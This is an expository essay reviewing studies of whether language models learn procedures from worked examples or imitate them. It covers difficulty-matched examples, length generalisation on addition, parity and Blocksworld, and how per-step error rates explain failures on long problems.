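Errors in reading models' answers have also distorted comparisons on newer models. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) found that common grading programs for the GSM8K word problems took the last number in the output as the answer. Models given no examples often put their answer in a box, as instructed, and the programs then picked up some other number. When Cheng and colleagues corrected this, the Qwen2.5 models did at least as well without worked examples as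 with them in most comparisons. Even examples chosen for having many steps only occasionally beat using no examples, and then by about 0.2 points. Some older and weaker models, such as Llama-2-7B, still gained from examples after the correction.

We can't learn much from changing the difficulty of the examples if the model does equally well without them. Its score will probably stay the same when the examples go from easy to hard, which would look like successful learning.

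### The questions missing from the easier conditions

A question at level 3 cannot have examples five levels easier, because the levels start at 1. The researchers seem to have left such questions out. The failure rates are all multiples of 1/50 when the examples are five levels easier and of 1/60 when they are four levels easier, and the denominator keeps rising by ten per level until it reaches 100 for examples at the question's own level. This would happen if each one-level drop in the examples' difficulty excluded the ten questions at one more level.

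The scores fit the same explanation. When the examples are five levels easier, every score is a multiple of 1/400, allowing for rounding. The weights for levels 6 to 10 add up to 40, so ten questions at each of those levels would give scores in multiples of 1/400. The scores for the easiest examples therefore almost certainly cover only the hardest 50 questions. The conditions with harder examples aren't affected, because the benchmark can generate problems above level 10.

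This matters most on edit distance, where the models had more trouble with the task itself. All the answers from GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Yi-34b could be parsed. Phi-2, a small open model, had some parse failures, shown in brackets.

| Examples | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Yi-34b | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.536 | 0.318 | 0.166 | 0.009 (0%) |
| Five levels easier | 0.387 | 0.417 | 0.000 | 0.210 (54%) |
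| Four levels easier | 0.556 | 0.367 | 0.000 | 0.300 (40%) |
| One level easier | 0.485 | 0.513 | 0.135 | 0.348 (16.7%) |
| Same level | 0.518 | 0.564 | 0.282 | 0.320 (13%) |
| One level harder | 0.535 | 0.535 | 0.089 | 0.115 (10%) |
| Five levels harder | 0.531 | 0.449 | 0.271 | 0.015 (0%) |

GPT-3.5 Turbo's score fell from 0.564 with examples at the same level to 0.417 with examples five levels easier. The researchers might have called this mimicry in an open model, but the whole drop could come from the change to harder questions. Suppose that with same-level examples the model got all 50 of the easiest questions right, which are worth 150 of the 550 points. Its score of 0.564 is 310 points, so it would have earned the other 160 from the 400 points on the harder half. That is a score of 0.40, slightly below the 0.417 it got with easier examples.

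The same argument covers only part of Yi-34b's results. When the examples were four levels easier, it got none of the 60 questions at levels 5 to 10 right. With examples at the same level, it earned 155 points, at most 100 of them from levels 1 to 4, so it must have answered at least six of the 60 harder questions correctly. The difference is unlikely to be chance, so the much easier examples probably did lower Yi-34b's score. However, examples one level *harder* also reduced its score, from 0.282 to 0.089, which doesn't fit the claim that it generalised well from harder ones.

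Phi-2 did the opposite of what the researchers described for open models. It scored about 0.3 with examples up to four levels easier and almost zero with examples four or five levels harder, even though nearly all its answers with those harder examples were readable. The researchers mentioned Phi-1.5, which had the same pattern, as an exception, so Phi-2 is the second exception among seven open models. An edit distance is a small whole number, so some of these correct answers may be guesses. A baseline that always gave the most common answer in the examples would show how many.

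Many of the smaller differences are also within sampling error. For a score near 50%, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / n), where n is the number of questions. That gives 5 points for 100 questions and 7 points for 50, so the 95% margins are about 10 and 14 points. The weighting raises the margin for the full set slightly, to about 11 points, because a few hard questions count heavily. The margin on the difference between a score on all 100 questions and one on the hardest 50 can be as much as 18 points. The drops for Yi-34b and Mistral-7b are well outside that margin, but most of the changes among the closed models are not.

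The tables contain some evidence that easy examples hurt two open models, Mistral-7b on array search and Yi-34b on edit distance, but they don't show that closed models learn the algorithm while open models mimic the solutions. All twelve models are also several generations old.

### Easy examples for hard questions

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, avoided the problem of unequal questions. They gave models the same hard questions after easy examples, after hard examples and after none. They then calculated how much of the benefit of hard examples the easy ones provided:

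(score with easy examples − score with none) / (score with hard examples − score with none)

If a model scores 40 with no examples, 55 with easy ones and 60 with hard ones, the easy examples raise its score by 15 points, which is 75% of the 20-point gain from the hard ones.

For Llama-2-70b, an open model, the figure was between 70% and 100% across school science, university science, trivia and GSM8K. On GSM8K, the easy examples took two or three steps and the hard questions took six to eleven. The researchers also tried a much wider gap, using university-level science questions. Examples from eighth-grade science recovered 74% of the benefit, and examples from third-grade science recovered 57%.

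Here an open model did well after easy examples, whereas *NPHardEval* reported the opposite for its open models. But it would be odd to say that Llama-2-70b learned university physics from ten questions for eight-year-olds. Hase and colleagues concluded that the examples brought out knowledge the model already had. Trivially simple prompts in the right format had a different effect, which was their evidence that the examples did more than show the format. They could not rule out that the model had seen some of the test questions in training.

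So a model can pass the difficulty test by recognising the task. This is the main weakness of treating a flat profile as evidence of learning, and choosing better questions doesn't remove it.

Harder examples can still be better, even if easy ones provide most of the benefit. *Complexity-Based Prompting for Multi-Step Reasoning* (2022) reported that two of OpenAI's GPT-3 models did better on mathematical problems when their worked examples had more steps. Harder examples also make the prompt longer, which might itself help, so the researchers also compared them with simpler examples that had the same total number of steps. A model may gain more from long solutions because they prompt it to write out its own work in more detail, or because they contain steps that short ones lack, and neither explanation would mean that it was mimicking.

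### Shallow and deep trees

A more recent experiment used invented facts, so the model could not already know the answers. Sun and Saparov (2025), in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, described imaginary categories and asked the model for the simplest hypotheses that would explain some observations. In an easy problem, Amy, Pamela and Jerry are all dalpists and all rainy, and the answer is that dalpists are rainy.

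The problem gets harder when the categories form a tree. Suppose Amy is a rompus, Pamela is a sarper and Jerry is a dalpist, and all rompuses and sarpers are dalpists. The simplest explanation is still that dalpists are rainy, but the model has to move up the tree to find the category that includes all three. A separate rule for each category would also explain the observations, but less simply. The hardest problems had trees four levels high and averaged 47 facts, 20 observations and between six and seven hypotheses to find.

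The researchers added eight worked examples to each prompt. In one condition, the examples had trees of the same height as the question's tree. In the other, every example had a tree of height one and a single hypothesis. When the trees had three or four levels, examples of matching height increased the share of answers that gave exactly the simplest hypotheses. The shallow examples produced no significant improvement.

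This looks like the pattern that *NPHardEval* called mimicry, but a simpler explanation is that the shallow examples leave out information about the task. A tree of height one has no intermediate categories, so these examples never show how to move up from a rompus to a dalpist. They also never show an answer with more than one hypothesis. Someone who read only these examples might reasonably think that the task was to find one rule. The difficulty of the examples and the information in them changed together, so we can't tell from this result which one mattered.

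Sun and Saparov used 100 questions in each condition and reported 95% intervals, which for a score of 50% would run from about 40% to 60%. With so few questions, they could easily miss a moderate benefit from the shallow examples. One improvement can also be statistically significant and another not, even if the difference between the two isn't significant. They call the matched examples only "slightly more helpful" overall. The comparison did not include the newest models in the paper, GPT-5.4 and o3.

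The wrong answers contain more direct evidence of copying. Some models proposed hypotheses about categories or people that were not in the question, and Sun and Saparov found that these names usually came from the examples. A model might conclude, for instance, that Mary is a dolphant when only the examples mention dolphants.

### One step at a time

Easy examples can also harm performance. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) found this in *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, using problems that combine two simple operations. In one of their tasks, an asterisk before a pair of words means that the model should replace each word with its opposite, so "* Dry Lie" becomes "Wet Stand". A hash sign after the words means that it should swap them, so "Sad Less #" becomes "Less Sad". A question with both symbols requires both operations, so the answer to "* Rich Humble #" is "Proud Poor".

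The prompts mixed examples of each operation alone with examples of the two combined. For most of the twelve open models, adding simple examples lowered accuracy on combined questions. Llama-13B's accuracy fell by an average of 7.5 points as the number of examples of each simple task rose from 2 to 30. Adding combined examples improved accuracy.

Liu and colleagues examined the models' wrong answers. Often the models had carried out only one of the two operations. The more examples of opposites the prompt contained, the more often the models gave opposites without swapping them. These errors are much better evidence of mimicry than a drop in accuracy, because they have the same form as the simple examples.

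Even so, the models may have been able to do both operations but not combine them. The researchers rewrote each simple example as a combined one with a step missing, and marked the gap with a special symbol. Accuracy improved, although the examples still showed the same simple operations. A model that could only copy whole solutions would have gained little from this change.

### Why a drop need not mean mimicry

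Which examples work best also depends on how hard the question is for the model. *AdaptMI* (2025) sorted mathematics questions into five levels by how often Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, could solve them. It then compared a fixed set of examples with examples chosen to match the skills each question needed. The matched examples did better than the fixed ones at levels 3 to 5 but worse at levels 1 and 2, the easiest, and they led to longer answers at every level. An experiment that left out the easiest questions could therefore find a benefit when the full set would show little or none.

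*Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (2026) also measured a question's difficulty by how often the model solved it without examples. Questions solved at least 80% of the time counted as easy, and those solved between 25% and 80% of the time counted as medium. For two small Qwen3 models, examples improved accuracy more on easy and medium questions than on hard ones. The researchers suggest that small models may fail on hard problems even when the prompt contains correct examples. If so, a low score on hard questions may depend little on which examples the model saw.

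Examples can also make a model worse at a task it does well without them. Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, changed the problems in the examples but kept every answer correct. For instance, in a word problem about adding 4 marbles and 7 marbles, they included the marbles' weight, which is irrelevant to the question and doesn't change the steps or the answer. Examples like these could reduce accuracy on ordinary problems, especially in smaller models and on harder tasks.

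Qiu and colleagues found the same effect in judging whether a sentence about a film is positive. They used 32 examples and repeated the test with 100 random selections. When they replaced ordinary examples with correctly labelled ones that contained negations, accuracy fell, sometimes below the score with no examples. The models could already judge sentiment, and the prompt included an instruction to do so. Their lower scores therefore show that the examples influenced them, but not that they lacked their own method.

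### What a sound test would need

To make sure the examples matter, an experimenter should first check that the model's score without examples leaves room for improvement, and that examples at the question's own level raise it. Every condition should then use the same questions. If a level 3 question can't be paired with examples five levels easier, it has to be dropped from every condition, including the one with no examples. The experimenter should also report the number of unreadable answers separately and read a sample of them.

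This test needs more questions than most of these studies used. To have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference between two scores near 50%, an experimenter needs about 390 questions in each condition. Asking the same questions in both conditions can reduce that number, because differences between the questions then matter less.

Testing on more questions won't help if the result depends on one particular set of examples. In *How Many Demonstrations Do You Need for In-context Learning?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested an early OpenAI model with each of eight worked examples separately. With a single random example, the model solved about 52% of GSM8K problems, but for 83% of the problems, at least one of the eight examples led to the right answer. Many answers therefore depended on which example the model was given.

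The order of the examples matters too, even for a much newer model. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2 the same 16 worked geometry examples in two orders. The model scored 80.4% when each example led smoothly to the next and 72.7% when the order had abrupt changes of direction. A comparison of easy and hard examples should therefore use several random selections and orders at each difficulty level, because order alone might account for a difference of about eight points.

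The easy examples must also contain enough information to identify the rule. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) compared examples that several rules could explain with examples that pointed more clearly to one rule. It kept the test questions, prompt format and number of examples the same for both. The more informative examples consistently improved accuracy, and the gap generally grew as the number of examples increased. Easy examples are often ambiguous, like the three sums without a carry.

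To test whether a model uses the steps in its examples at all, Chung and colleagues gave every geometry example the steps from the first one, leaving the questions and answers unchanged. With 16 examples, this made almost no difference to Qwen3-14B, which scored 66.2% with the right steps and 67.0% with the mismatched ones. With 128 examples, the scores were 73.1% and 70.6%. The researchers take the second gap as evidence that the model absorbs procedures from the examples. They may be right, but the gap is only 2.5 points, and going from 16 to 128 examples still produced about half the improvement when nearly all the steps belonged to another problem.

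Finally, this test also needs a procedure that the model doesn't already know, and edit distance and array search are standard textbook problems. An experimenter could invent a form of addition in which a column that reaches ten passes 2 to the next column instead of 1. Short worked examples could show every operation, including what to do with the last carry. The answer to 58 + 67 would be 235 under the invented rule, while a model that fell back on ordinary addition would answer 125. The same rule would work on longer sums, so the experimenter could make the questions harder without requiring any operation that the examples left out.

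## Can a model carry a demonstrated procedure to longer problems?

A model can sometimes carry a demonstrated procedure to longer problems. In 2022, a model was shown three additions worked out in great detail, with answers of at most five digits, and then correctly solved 90.5% of additions with 19-digit answers. In 2024, GPT-4 was shown how to stack two and three blocks but did badly on taller stacks. Newer models can build stacks of more than a hundred blocks, but they may not need any examples to do it.

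The cleanest way to make a problem harder is to make it longer, because the procedure can stay the same while the number of steps grows. School addition works the same way in the thirtieth column as in the third, so a few short sums can show every operation that a long sum needs. We should still expect some drop in accuracy on longer problems, since they give a model more chances to make a mistake, but that doesn't easily explain a collapse just beyond the demonstrated length.

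### Coin flips and short programs

*Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models* (Anil, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used two tasks. In the parity task, the model decides whether a list of zeros and ones contains an odd or an even number of ones. The simplest procedure is to go through the list from left to right and keep track of whether the count of ones so far is odd or even. In the other task, the model follows a short computer program that sets variables to true or false, then reports the value of the last variable.

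The researchers first fine-tuned versions of Google's LaMDA with between 244 million and 64 billion weights. Fine-tuning means training a model further on a task, which changes its weights. On parity, they trained the models on lists of up to about 20 digits and tested them on lists of up to 40. The models were almost perfect at the lengths they had trained on, but their accuracy fell quickly on longer lists. The same happened with the programs, and larger models did little better than smaller ones.

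A variant of the parity test suggests why. Every list had 30 digits, and only the number of ones changed. Models trained on lists with 10 to 20 ones got all such lists right, but did no better than guessing on lists with fewer or more. Anil and colleagues think the models learned to count the ones all at once and map the total to an answer, instead of working through the list. If so, learning the answer for a total of 20 doesn't help with a total of 21.

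Fine-tuning on written-out steps didn't solve the problem. On lists longer than those in training, the models made mistakes even in the first few steps, which they got right on shorter lists. Slips that build up over a long solution can't explain these early errors.

Prompting with worked examples, without fine-tuning, worked much better on parity. The researchers reworded the task as a story about a coin that some people flip and others don't. Each example involved only three or four people, and its solution stated whether the coin was heads or tails after each person's turn. The largest LaMDA, with 128 billion weights, could then write correct solutions 20 steps long. Examples that gave only the answers worked poorly even on short problems.

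Anil and colleagues call this ability "variable length template matching". A template that the model can repeat as often as the problem requires, with the right state of the coin each time, is an algorithm for parity, so on this task there is no real difference between copying the template properly and following the procedure.

The layout probably helped. The question numbered the flips, and each line of the solution repeated the number and the person's name, which made the next flip and the stopping point easy to identify.

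Prompting with steps worked less well on the programs. Fine-tuning a model with worked examples in its prompts helped on coin flips, including long ones, but made little difference on longer programs. Anil and colleagues suggest that the benefit depends on how good the model already was at the task. If they are right, the coin examples may have partly brought out an ability from earlier training, so the success on 20 flips isn't clear evidence that the model learned the procedure from the prompt.

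### An addition prompt with every carry written out

Zhou and colleagues tried to make the steps in the examples explicit enough to leave little room for misinterpretation. They called this algorithmic prompting and tested it on OpenAI's Codex.

An ordinary worked example is very different. The one for 128 + 367 reads 128 + 300 + 67 = 428 + 67 = 495. This splits the second number into easier parts but doesn't show how to add them. The splitting is also inconsistent, since 67 stays whole here but 29 becomes 20 + 9 in the next example. That example also states that 9980 + 20 is 10000 without showing any of the three carries involved.

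The algorithmic prompt shows how to add two numbers written as lists of digits, working from the right. Each step copies out the remaining digits, adds the last digit of each number and calculates the carry.

| Digits remaining | Sum, including the carry | Answer so far | New carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1,2,8] and [3,6,7] | 8 + 7 + 0 = 15 | [5] | (15 − 5)/10 = 1 |
| [1,2] and [3,6] | 2 + 6 + 1 = 9 | [9,5] | (9 − 9)/10 = 0 |
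| [1] and [3] | 1 + 3 + 0 = 4 | [4,9,5] | (4 − 4)/10 = 0 |

The prompt also notes whether each sum is above or below 10, gives the length of each list, and states at the end that no digits or carries remain. The other two examples are 9980 + 29 and 802 + 7145. They show what to do when one number runs out of digits first, and when the last carry adds a new digit to the answer. Together, the three examples cover every operation that a longer sum needs.

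Zhou and colleagues wrote similar prompts for three other tasks. The table compares the accuracy of this type of prompt with that of the best alternative, on problems longer than any in the examples. Length means the number of digits in the answer, except for parity, where it means the number of items in the list.

| Task | Longest example | Length tested | Algorithmic prompt | Best alternative | Reduction in errors |
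|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 5 | 19 | 90.5% | 9.5% | about 9 times |
| Subtraction | 5 | 14 | 65.6% | 16.7% | about 2 times |
| Multiplication | 6 | 7 | 79.7% | 5.5% | about 5 times |
| Parity | 8 | 20 | 95.0% | 50.0% | about 10 times |

The addition result is the most impressive, since the answers were almost four times as long as any in the prompt. Accuracy on parity also stayed high, at around 80% on lists of up to 30 digits. The multiplication result gives little evidence about length generalisation, because the test answers were only one digit longer than those in the examples. Every multiplication problem also had at least one number below 1,000, and the model worked out many of the smaller products without intermediate steps.

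The algorithmic prompts were much longer than the alternatives, and the extra length alone might have helped. To check this, the researchers filled a prompt of the same length with additions and subtractions that showed only answers, but accuracy did not improve.

### Vague steps and wrong steps

Omitting even small details from the prompt hurt performance. Codex did noticeably worse on long sums when the prompt stated each carry but not the equation that produced it. An older format, which gave only the remaining digits, the answer so far and the carry, worked extremely badly. Adding a line such as 8 + 7 + 0 = 15 to each step helped a lot. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the sparse format was regular enough to stop the model from giving memorised answers, but too vague to show it what to do instead.

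Wrong steps lowered accuracy even more. The researchers changed a digit in the equations, so that a step might read 8 + 6 + 0 = 15 where the 6 should be a 7. Accuracy fell slightly when a minority of the steps contained errors, and fell to almost zero when every step did.

This result is very different from the one for word problems, where false equations hardly mattered. Codex had presumably seen a lot of ordinary addition in training, yet it didn't fall back on that knowledge when the prompt was wrong. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the model was following the algorithm in the prompt. The result shows that the model depended on the steps, but accuracy counts only correct sums, so we can't tell which rule the model took from the faulty steps.

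With the correct prompt, the model never got the sum of two digits wrong and almost never miscalculated a carry. More than half of its wrong solutions contained an error in copying the remaining digits of the second number. These errors mostly came early, when the lists were longest. So the model seems to have had the right procedure for addition, and its main weakness was copying long lists.

The model still relied on what it had learned in training to interpret the prompt. The examples used the abbreviations "Len" and "Max" for the length of a list and the larger of two numbers. In a version of the prompt with little other English, replacing these with meaningless strings lowered accuracy, and replacing them with misleading terms such as "Min" lowered it much more. If the model had taken the procedure purely from the pattern of the steps, changing the terms should not have affected its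 accuracy.

Codex also had trouble using the procedure inside a larger problem. When the worked solutions to word problems included the full addition steps, the model became worse at working out what to add. The researchers partly solved this by having one copy of the model plan the solution and another, given the addition prompt, do the sums. On 50 word problems with large numbers, this raised the share of correct answers from 27.4% to 55.8%. Accuracy on the sums rose from 61.9% to 98.4%, but the share of problems the model set up correctly fell from 70.6% to 57.7%.

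### Stacking blocks

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, tested the same idea on planning and reached a much more negative conclusion. They used Blocksworld, a standard test in which a planner moves blocks one at a time into a given arrangement. In the simplest version, every block starts on the table and the goal is a single stack. The planner only has to find the bottom block and add the others in the order the goal specifies.

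Stechly and colleagues compared prompts that ranged from general to narrow. The examples showed stacks of two and three blocks, and the test problems had between 3 and 20 blocks. The most general kind of worked example could suit any planning problem. It stated the position of the blocks before and after each move and explained why the move was allowed. A narrower prompt gave a method for any Blocksworld problem, which was to put all the blocks on the table and then build the goal. The narrowest prompt reported here showed only how to build a stack from blocks already on the table. The figures are the percentages of 261 simple stacking problems that each model solved.

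| Prompt | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 19.1 | 10.0 | 3.8 |
| Stacking examples without steps | 18.0 | 15.7 | 8.8 |
| Why each move is allowed | 15.3 | 4.6 | 6.9 |
| Take apart, then rebuild | 37.1 | 37.1 | 51.3 |
| Stacking only | 40.6 | 24.5 | 59.3 |

Stechly and colleagues' figures don't support their claim that only the most specific prompt kept anything close to the full improvement. For GPT-4, the prompt with a method for any Blocksworld problem gave 86% of the stacking prompt's improvement, and for Claude 3 Opus it worked considerably better than the stacking prompt.

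Their evidence about length is stronger. Whichever prompt they used, accuracy fell sharply as the stacks grew taller than those in the examples. The models did best when the goal was always in alphabetical order, so they only had to add the next letter each time. The researchers concluded that the models were matching patterns and had not learned a general procedure.

They found similar drops when GPT-4 Turbo had to join the last letters of a list of words. On long lists, worked examples no longer helped it get the right answer, but its answers still tended to contain the right letters, though in the wrong order or number. This does look like mimicry, because the model kept the form of the solution after it stopped getting the content right.

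Coin flips were again an exception. After examples with at most four flips, GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy stayed above 90% up to 30 flips. But the examples may have taught it very little, since over all the coin problems it scored 98.9% with worked examples and 95.7% with only an instruction to think step by step. On the last-letter task, it scored 51.1% with examples and 52.5% with only the instruction. The model's success on coins and its failure on letters both seem to depend mostly on what it could already do without examples.

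Stechly and colleagues also tried to rule out simple slips. GPT-4 Turbo got all 118 possible single-digit calculations right when tested on them separately, but still failed on long chains of them. The researchers concluded that the model had not learned the algorithm from the examples. But a long chain also requires the model to find the right part of the expression and copy the rest correctly. The 118 calculations didn't test either skill, and Codex's errors on long sums came from copying.

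### What newer models can do

Newer models have largely overcome the failure on tall stacks. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave models 45 new Blocksworld problems with 5 to 477 blocks. GPT-3.5 solved none and GPT-4.1 solved 3, but GPT-5 solved 21 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 34. The best of three conventional planning programs solved 29, with a limit of 30 minutes per problem.

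The examples in the prompt came from two other kinds of planning problem, not from Blocksworld. In their written reasoning, the Gemini models often moved every block to the table and then built the goal from scratch. Stechly and colleagues had tried to teach GPT-4 this same method, but the newer models used it without seeing it in the prompt.

Corrêa and colleagues also replaced all the names in the problems with random strings, so that nothing mentioned blocks or stacking. GPT-5's score fell from 21 to 12, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's only fell from 34 to 31. However, Gemini's reasoning consistently identified the renamed problem as Blocksworld.

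Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) ran the closest recent counterpart to the 2024 test in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*. They gave Gemini 3 Pro the rules of Blocksworld, one solved example and a new problem. Each problem required digging between 4 and 220 specified blocks out of separate towers and stacking them. The model found the shortest possible plans for some problems with more than 100 blocks to stack. In 2024, GPT-4 had trouble with far fewer blocks, even when they were all already on the table.

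However, Gemini solved only about 58% of the problems, and failures became common among the largest. Bohnet and colleagues write that its successful plans were always optimal, but they also report that it solved only 21% of the problems optimally, so nearly two-thirds of its successful plans must have contained unnecessary moves. When each tower held two of the required blocks instead of one, the success rate stayed the same, but the plans were typically 25% to 35% longer than necessary.

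The single example in these prompts gave a problem and its shortest plan, without the reasoning behind it. A model that then solves much larger problems has to supply most of the method itself. So the experiment shows that the model can apply a procedure to problems of that size, but it provides little evidence about whether the model learned the procedure from the example.

Arithmetic has improved too, as long as the model can reason before it answers. According to *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025), GPT-5 scored 98.4% on addition and 97.8% on multiplication at its highest reasoning setting, so worked examples can't add much there. At its lowest setting, it scored 76.6% and 14.2%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 91.0% on addition at its highest setting, but only 42.2% on multiplication.

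Some of the old failures come back when a model has to answer without writing out its reasoning. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that most models get over 90% of three-digit multiplications right this way, but that even frontier models cannot do five-digit ones. Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, looked for the smallest problem that GPT-5.2 would get wrong when told to give only the answer. On parity, the model was right on every list of up to four digits but failed on 11000, which contains two ones. In multiplication, it was right for every pair of numbers up to 126, but gave 127 × 82 as 10,314 instead of 10,414.

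Sato's test counts a single mistake as a failure, so GPT-5.2's failure doesn't mean it usually gets five-digit parity wrong. Still, Codex could solve most 30-digit lists in 2022 when it wrote out every step. Writing down intermediate results can matter more than how advanced the model is.

### Showing how to choose the next step

The algorithmic prompt for addition and the block-stacking prompts all contained correct steps, but they differed in how fully they specified the next step. In the addition prompt, each line contains everything the model needs to write the next one. The model always takes the last digit from each list, adds the carry and shortens the lists. The block-stacking prompt that explained why each move was allowed showed how to check a move but not how to choose one, and many allowed moves lead away from the goal. This may be why it helped the models so little, even though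 it was very detailed.

Armony, Meroño-Peñuela and Canal (2025), in *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?*, report a similar pattern with models from 2026. When the models planned the work of satellites, seeing a worked example that tracked the state of the problem from step to step helped them mostly to avoid illegal actions. With this tracking, 96% of their plans consisted entirely of allowed actions, but only 17% reached the goal. With an example that lacked it, the figures were 44% and 10%.

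These figures are averages over eight models, several of them small, and exclude responses without a readable plan. Three of the strongest models, from different companies, had the same overall success rate of 39% on this task, so something in the test may have limited their scores.

The examples also have to require the same operations as the test problems, and small changes to a task can matter. With worked examples, GPT-4 Turbo solved 51% of the last-letter problems, but only 26% when the letter it needed moved one place along with each new word, so that "cat, dog, sun" gives "con". Codex had a similar weakness on addition problems.

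Explicit steps can also make fine-tuning work on longer problems, despite the failures Anil and colleagues found. In *The Imitation Game* (2025), a model with 7 billion weights was trained on solutions that spelled out every small operation, like the steps of a simple computer. It then handled longer inputs better than DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion weights. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) describes small models that learned addition from written-out solutions to five-digit sums, using an external memory with pointers to keep their place in the numbers. They then added 1,000-digit numbers without a mistake.

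## Does failure on harder problems show mimicry?

Failure on harder problems is weak evidence of mimicry by itself. A model that has the right procedure will still fail on long problems if it makes occasional mistakes. Codex, for example, got long sums wrong mainly by miscopying digits. But occasional mistakes are a poor explanation if a model breaks down on problems one step longer than its examples, or solves long problems but fails on shorter ones.

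### The argument and its weak premise

The argument from failure to mimicry goes roughly like this:

1. One algorithm solves a task at every level of difficulty.
2. A model that has the algorithm will therefore solve problems at every level.
3. This model solves the easy problems but not the hard ones.
4. So it doesn't have the algorithm, and must have solved the easy problems some other way.

The first premise follows from the definition of an algorithm, and the third is a test result. The second is true only of a person or machine that never makes mistakes and always has enough room to finish. A pocket calculator with an eight-digit display adds by a correct procedure, but it can't show the sum of 99,999,999 and 1. Someone who knows how to add will probably still get the wrong total for a column of a thousand numbers.

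Even a small error rate per step can make a model fail most long problems. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, its mistakes are independent, and one mistake spoils the answer. It then solves a problem of n steps with probability pⁿ. If p is 0.99, the model solves 90% of problems with 10 steps, 61% with 50, 37% with 100 and 13% with 200, even though it follows the same procedure at every length.

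In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) calculate how long a task can get before a model's success rate falls to s. If the model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, the length is ln(s)/ln(p). A model that gets 99% of steps right falls to 50% at about 69 steps, and one that gets 99.9% right falls to 50% at about 693. A test of single steps would barely distinguish these two models.

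The effect is even larger when each increase in difficulty multiplies the number of steps. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another with the help of a third. The player moves one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. The table shows how often a model would succeed if it had a fixed error rate.

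| Disks | Moves | 99% of moves right | 99.9% of moves right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% | 94% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% | 60% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

In the third column, the model goes from solving most puzzles to solving almost none when three disks are added. This would look like a sudden collapse on a graph, even though the model is as accurate on its two-hundredth move as on its first.

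### Looking at single steps

Per-step accuracy distinguishes slips from a missing procedure better than whole-problem accuracy does. Suppose the worked examples are sums with up to five columns, and two models each get 99% of columns right on sums of that length. On longer sums, the first model stays at 99%, while the second drops to 50% from the sixth column onwards.

| Columns in the sum | Step accuracy stays level | Step accuracy drops after column 5 |
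|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 95% |
| 6 | 94% | 48% |
| 10 | 90% | 3% |
| 20 | 82% | under 0.01% |

Both models do worse on longer sums, but only the second model's accuracy falls sharply just past the lengths shown in the examples, which suggests mimicry. The first model's accuracy per column stays level, which suggests that its errors are slips in execution. Codex resembled the first model on addition. It got 90.5% of sums with 19-digit answers right, which requires getting about 99.5% of the columns right.

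To test whether a model can carry out each step of an algorithm, researchers can give it a correct partial solution and ask only for the next step. Counting the wrong lines in a full solution doesn't measure this, because one wrong carry can make every later line wrong even if the model computes those lines correctly. *LEAD* (2026) includes a next-step test for the Tower of Hanoi. The model receives the winning strategy and the current position, then writes one move and the position that results. A model might choose the right disk but record its new place wrongly, which would suggest poor bookkeeping. Choosing the wrong disk would be better evidence that it can't apply the strategy.

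Step accuracy can also fall for reasons other than mimicry. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The prompt supplied the whole plan and all the necessary knowledge, so the model only had to carry out the steps.

Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. But when they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best one, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A constant error rate would have to be about 4.5% per step to produce that result, far higher than its error rate on the first step, so its accuracy must have fallen as the task went on.

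One cause was the model's own earlier mistakes. Sinha and colleagues edited the conversation so that a chosen share of the earlier totals were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. The more errors the history contained, the more new ones the models made. Even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3, which were almost perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, did worse when the history contained errors. This is arguably mimicry, but of the model's own mistakes instead of the demonstrations. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer were unaffected, even when every earlier total was wrong.

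An experimenter should therefore check whether accuracy still falls when the model's earlier steps are correct, and whether the fall begins once problems become harder than the worked examples. Earlier errors can't explain the mistakes that Anil and colleagues saw in the first few steps on long lists of zeros and ones.

### Failures that slips don't explain

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, made an influential case that models match patterns. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on three tasks, including multiplication, for which they used about 1.8 million problems. The model became almost perfect on problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones. Fine-tuning it on solutions with every step written out led to the same result. The model still didn't generalise when they kept training it on multiplication long after its scores had stopped improving, which cost $50,000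 for the version without steps.

Slips are unlikely to explain why a model fails on harder problems. A model that solves nearly all the largest problems in its training range must make very few errors per step, so slightly larger problems should lower its score by only a few points.

The researchers also compared GPT-3's answers with its training data and found that the partial calculations behind its correct answers appeared there significantly more often than those behind its wrong ones. In one test, GPT-3 multiplied four-digit numbers by two-digit numbers, a size missing from its training. Of its correct answers, 82.3% came after working that contained at least one error, so it can't have got them by following its written steps correctly. Dziri and colleagues suggest that it had memorised many of the products.

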